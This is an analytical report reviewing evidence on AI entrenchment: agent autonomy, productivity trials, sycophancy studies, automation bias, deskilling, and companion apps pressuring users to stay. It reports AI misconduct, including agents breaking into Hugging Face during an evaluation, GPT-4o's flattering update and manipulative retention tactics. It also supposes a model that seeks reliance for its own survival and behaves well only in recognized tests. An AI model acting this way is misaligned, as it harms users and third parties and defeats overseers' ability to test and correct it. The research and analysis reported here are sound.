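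Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were giving the agent more autonomy partly for reasons other than better models. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If so, an agent's role could keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving. The growth was limited to the extremes, however. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest stretches got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

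Agents also ask for access. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was requesting missing credentials or other access 12 percent of the time and seeking approval before acting 11 percent of the time. The person it asks has a good reason to agree, because they are in the middle of a task and want to finish it.

Most agents still work under some kind of restriction. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It estimated that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, 73 percent had a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent were irreversible. Humans were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest (87 percent), so people supervise least closely where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Claude itself classified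 the actions, and about half were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in benefits offices or hospitals. They also exclude anybody who uses only a competitor's agents.

### Signs that adopters can still leave

AI seems to be making some software easier to do without. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. If the benefits office could do the same, it could rewrite the payment and budgeting programs that read its model's output for much less than contractors charged to write them. That would support Duncan Sabien's point that AI lowers switching costs. The evidence is indirect, because deciding not to buy a product is easier than removing one that other programs depend on. These organizations may come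 to depend on the coding agents instead.

The 16.1 percent of AI-using businesses that replaced existing software or equipment are better evidence, because they did remove something. This shows that a better product can displace an installed one, and one could displace an AI system in the same way. But some of what these businesses removed was presumably their fallback, like the benefits office's old rules software.

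Adopters also appear willing to limit their use of AI when it gets expensive. About 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organization's use of it. An organization that couldn't function without AI would have to pay and cut other spending. Most respondents still planned to spend more on AI, so this looks like ordinary budgeting rather than a move away from AI.

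Headline figures from adoption surveys don't show how many businesses stop using AI. Suppose 20 businesses in a hundred use AI in January and 25 do in December. Five may have started and none stopped, or fifteen may have started and ten stopped. The first case would suggest that businesses seldom stop, while the second would mean that half of the January users stopped within the year, but the Census Bureau's headline figure would be the same in both. Ramp's measure has a similar weakness, because a firm that switches AI vendors counts as a paying customer both before and after the switch. Measuring the strength of system dependence would require data on individual firms and products.

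The difficulty and expense of removing AI are even harder to measure, because most adopters have never tried to remove it. A survey could ask them how long they could do the same work without AI, who would do that work, and when they last tested working without it. Their answers about past tests would be more reliable than their estimates. Current records contain far more information about how organizations adopt AI than about how hard or expensive it would be for them to stop using it.

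### Customers after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If customers drop vendors whose systems misbehave, some of OpenAI's customers might have used its products less afterward.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) studied users of the company's two business plans before and after the break-in. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active business user rose to 3.5 times their earlier level for OpenAI's most advanced models and to 1.4 times for all its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

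These figures can't show whether any customers left. A company that canceled its subscription in August would have no active users in November, so it would drop out of the average instead of lowering it. If the customers who left had been light users, losing them would have raised the average. OpenAI also released two new families of models, in July and September, and people may have been trying them out. Comparing April with November would also miss a dip in August that had recovered by the autumn. Monthly cancellations and renewals would be much more informative, especially for customers who were using the models before July.

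Even if nobody left, that would be only weak evidence of entrenchment. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, not working for customers, and the break-in harmed another company. A customer whose own work was going well could reasonably have seen no need to leave, just as the benefits office might not react to harm that falls on claimants. A better test would be a fault that damaged customers' own records, in a product they had already connected to their accounts and built procedures around.

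## Experiments on whether people can tell what serves them

The objection that people integrate only what serves them assumes that they can tell what serves them. Experiments can test this assumption by measuring how an AI system affected people and comparing that with how they believed it affected them. Usage records are not enough for this, because they show what people did with the system but not whether it was good for them.

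### Developers who thought AI was saving them time

The best-known test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to supply 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly selected the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer with it.

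Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine learning researchers 38 percent. The programmers' mistake is more surprising because they had recorded the time for every task themselves. But each had only about 15 tasks, which varied in difficulty, so a 19 percent difference would be hard to see without sorting and averaging the times. Apparently, people can use a tool for months, record how long their work takes, and still be wrong about whether the tool helps.

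This trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It tested tools from the first half of 2025 on large projects with strict standards, and its uncertainty range ran from 2 to 39 percent slower. METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, though both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR thinks the real saving was larger, and it concluded in its February 2026 progress report that newer models speed developers up materially. So developers who kept their AI tools through early 2025 for a mistaken reason soon had tools that justified their confidence, but an adopter can't count on later models to fix a hidden fault.

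METR thought the saving was larger because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to their reluctance. Still, these were skilled people who could do the work without AI, and many preferred not to, even for money.

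Developers seem to know roughly which tasks AI helps them with more, even if they misjudge how much it helps. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12 percent time saving on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

People still report much larger gains from AI than measurements show. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, which would mean two thirds less time per task. The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers that evidence weak. The survey covered different people and newer tools than the follow-up trial, so the gap between the two isn't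 all error. But METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Errors like these affect how much harm an adopter will tolerate before it drops a faulty system. In the earlier example, the benefits office tolerated up to $6.5 million of harm a year, partly because the system saved it $2 million a year. If the staff only imagined that saving, the office should have tolerated no more than $4.5 million, but it would still tolerate up to $6.5 million for as long as it believed the saving was real.

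### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy makes a good test case because flattery and agreement can please users and harm them at the same time.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the endorsing model were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the endorsing model as objective or fair. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but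 didn't make it less persuasive.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval but had no group that got no advice, so they can't show that the flattering model left people worse off than thinking the quarrel over alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group, and its results are much more reassuring. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to flatter more.

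The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their first leaning on average, and made their answers slightly more accurate where a correct answer existed. More than four fifths of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot probably helped because even a biased set of arguments contained things people hadn't thought of. Most of this benefit disappeared with the more flattering chatbot, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as with no AI.

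The two studies' results may differ because of what the advice left out. A flattering model can still give someone the facts they need to decide how to invest, but someone in a quarrel mostly lacks the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention. A caseworker who asks the benefits model to confirm a refusal is more like the person in a quarrel, because the claimant isn't there to give their side.

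Whether the market would correct sycophancy depends on what users reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model under four sets of instructions. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and another 198 get its comments on their emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the most flattering one. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The emails they wrote with it were no better or worse.

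| Study | Users' view of a model less flattering than usual | Users' view of a model more flattering than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality, less trustworthy, less worth returning to | No test |
| Naveed and Fain | Less satisfying than the ordinary model, and less trustworthy | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No test | Less useful and less enjoyable |

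The endorsing model in Cheng and colleagues' study counts as an ordinary model here, since it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The results suggest that people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. This is reassuring about future models, because customers aren't pushing vendors to add more flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear upward trend across 54 other models. But a vendor that corrected the flattery already present would probably see its ratings fall, even though its product would be more accurate.

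People can recognize flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants scored deliberately sycophantic chatbots at 4.36 for uncritical agreement in conversations about moral questions, and less sycophantic ones at 2.39. But people may not think of it unprompted. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, without being told to expect a difference. They felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic one, yet rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. One participant marked the less sycophantic chatbot down as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory.

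Users' confidence doesn't show whether an AI system serves them either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find the rule behind sequences of numbers. When a sycophantic AI gave them examples that fitted their guess, they found the rule less often but became more confident. Random examples worked better because some of them contradicted the guess. Surveys of staff satisfaction and confidence would therefore reveal little about this kind of fault. An office would do better to ask staff how often the system had disagreed with them.

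### The update that users preferred

OpenAI made much the same mistake with a live product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a passage Willison quotes from that account, OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but it did well in A/B tests, which compare ratings from users given different versions, and OpenAI launched it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

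The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the release. Defenders of the objection can reasonably cite this case, because users complained about a bad version of one of the world's most popular products and the company responded.

The correction was easy, though, because the flattery was extreme enough for users to notice at once, the previous version was ready to restore, and nobody had built anything around a three-day-old model. Milder flattery might have raised the ratings just as much without drawing complaints, leaving the ratings as the only evidence and a reason to keep the new version.

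### Accepting wrong advice

The benefits office's remaining caseworkers might not catch the model's wrong decisions, because people tend to accept a machine's wrong advice. Researchers call this automation bias, and experience only partly protects against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the rating was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent.

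Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been taught about AI's weaknesses. Sánchez treats such results as preliminary because most come from single studies or artificial reading tests. Experimenters also plant far more errors than a good system would make, which exaggerates the overall harm, although frequent errors ought to make people more suspicious.

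Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, physicians without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access would have done better by accepting all of its answers. But people can't easily tell which answers to accept, so a human check may remove some of a system's good decisions and leave many of its bad ones.

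Changing when people see an AI's advice helps somewhat. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested having people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, the same pattern Naveed and Fain found with the accurate chatbot. A benefits office could require caseworkers to write down their own decision on some claims before seeing the model's recommendation, but they would probably dislike this, and the office would lose some of the time the model saves.

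### What use does to the fallback

People also need to judge whether they could still manage without the system. The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens people's ability to work without it comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that adopted such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after adoption. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

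The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the decline. But the study was observational, and something else at the clinics may have changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas rarer, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having marks on the screen, a habit they could presumably correct faster than a loss of skill.

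A newer study in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the uncertainty, their odds of finding one may have fallen by as much as 24 percent. The Polish study estimated a fall of 31 percent for adenomas.

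The Norwegian trial wasn't randomized either, and it used a different product. It also found that AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. The evidence for deskilling among experienced doctors is mixed, and even the Polish result is a loss of about a fifth, which in the models of skill erosion leaves a return to unassisted work fairly easy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning with AI improved trainees' later performance, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

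There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap between the groups' quiz scores was widest on debugging, the skill people need to notice that an AI's work is wrong.

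How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it do the whole job finished fastest, in under 20 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These were two of six patterns among roughly 26 people, who chose their own approach, so the best scores may reflect the people more than the method.

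Larger experiments with other tasks had similar results. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better while they had it, but after it was removed they did worse than people who had never had it and gave up more readily. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse without it later. All of these experiments are short, and none shows what happens after years in a job. They fit the concern about the benefits office's newest staff much better than the concern about its veterans.

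### What the system contributes

In the experiments described so far, people mostly misled themselves, helped by a model that agreed with them. Some AI products go further and encourage people to rely on them or keep using them.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes that users had said to six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, replies like these increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app for good. One of the six apps used none of these tactics.

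General-purpose models show milder versions. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), uses 660 prompts to test for manipulative design, including favoring the developer's own products and trying to befriend users to keep them coming back. Such patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations on average across 14 models. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests more directly whether an assistant leaves people able to run their own affairs, for example by encouraging them to learn and leaving important decisions to them. It found that assistants did this to a low to moderate degree, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at refraining from influencing users' values. Both benchmarks tested models that are now well behind the best ones.

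None of this shows that a model has a goal of staying in use. A vendor that trains a model on ratings or time spent will get behavior that raises ratings or time spent, as OpenAI did in April 2025, even if the model has no view of its own future. A model might also discourage learning because users ask for finished answers and reward it for giving them. Favoritism toward the developer's products serves the developer. If the benefits office's vendor changed how it trained its model, all of these behaviors could disappear in the next update.

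If the model instead had a long-term aim of its own, its efforts to encourage reliance should depend on whether they could affect its survival. Researchers could tell a model in some conversations that the office was about to choose between it and a rival, and in others that the decision was already final, and compare its advice about keeping the old rules software. They could also check whether it accepted lower ratings now to become harder to replace later, which training on ratings alone would never teach it. *DarkBench*, *HumanAgencyBench* and the study of goodbyes didn't run these tests. They are good evidence that reliance-seeking behavior exists and that commercial training can produce it, which is enough for the version of the entrenchment argument in which nobody plans the entrenchment.

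The cause matters to an adopter mainly because it affects the remedy. Rules on training and design can deal with a habit that comes from engagement targets, but a model with its own aim might behave well in every test it recognized.

### From individuals to institutions

Unlike a single chatbot user, a benefits office can audit decisions, write tests into a contract and compare results across thousands of cases. How much these advantages help depends on what the office measures. Collecting more opinions wouldn't help much, because people tend to misjudge AI in the same direction. The programmers in METR's study and the outside experts all overestimated the benefit, so averaging their guesses would still have given the wrong answer.

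Breast screening shows how well an institution can judge a system when it measures the results properly. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists in the usual way or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Before the next screening round, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women turned up in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so radiologists using AI had detected more cancers without missing more. An adopter with evidence like this knows that the system serves its patients, at least on those measures, without relying on radiologists' impressions of it.

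Institutions can also test people without AI to see whether they still have the skills whose loss it might be hiding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site where nobody enforces limits on AI, and checked which of them reached two international contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. The pattern is consistent with qualifying rounds that let through people who use AI to support their practice and stop those who use it as a substitute. The data are observational, but driving tests rely on the same principle. Most organizations don't run such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that existing records track AI use far better than they track whether people are still learning.

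OpenAI had expert testers and controlled comparisons before the April 2025 update, but it let user ratings outweigh the testers' doubts. An institution would make the same mistake if its procurement rule scored claims systems by user satisfaction.

Some evidence suggests that feedback corrects people's judgment. In METR's survey, its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the earlier error made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot was, if anything, less likely to push people further toward their first leaning if they used AI at least weekly. Practice may explain this, or the people who take to AI may have been more careful to begin with.

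The best feedback comes from comparing work done with the system to similar work done without it, but this comparison gets harder to make as adoption spreads. METR had this problem within a year. Developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, so METR began to lose its comparison group and had to start redesigning the study. In the first few months, a benefits office could randomly assign claims to caseworkers with and without the model, then have a second caseworker judge the decisions without knowing which ones were made with it. Five years later, the office would first have to find caseworkers who could still decide a claim without the model.
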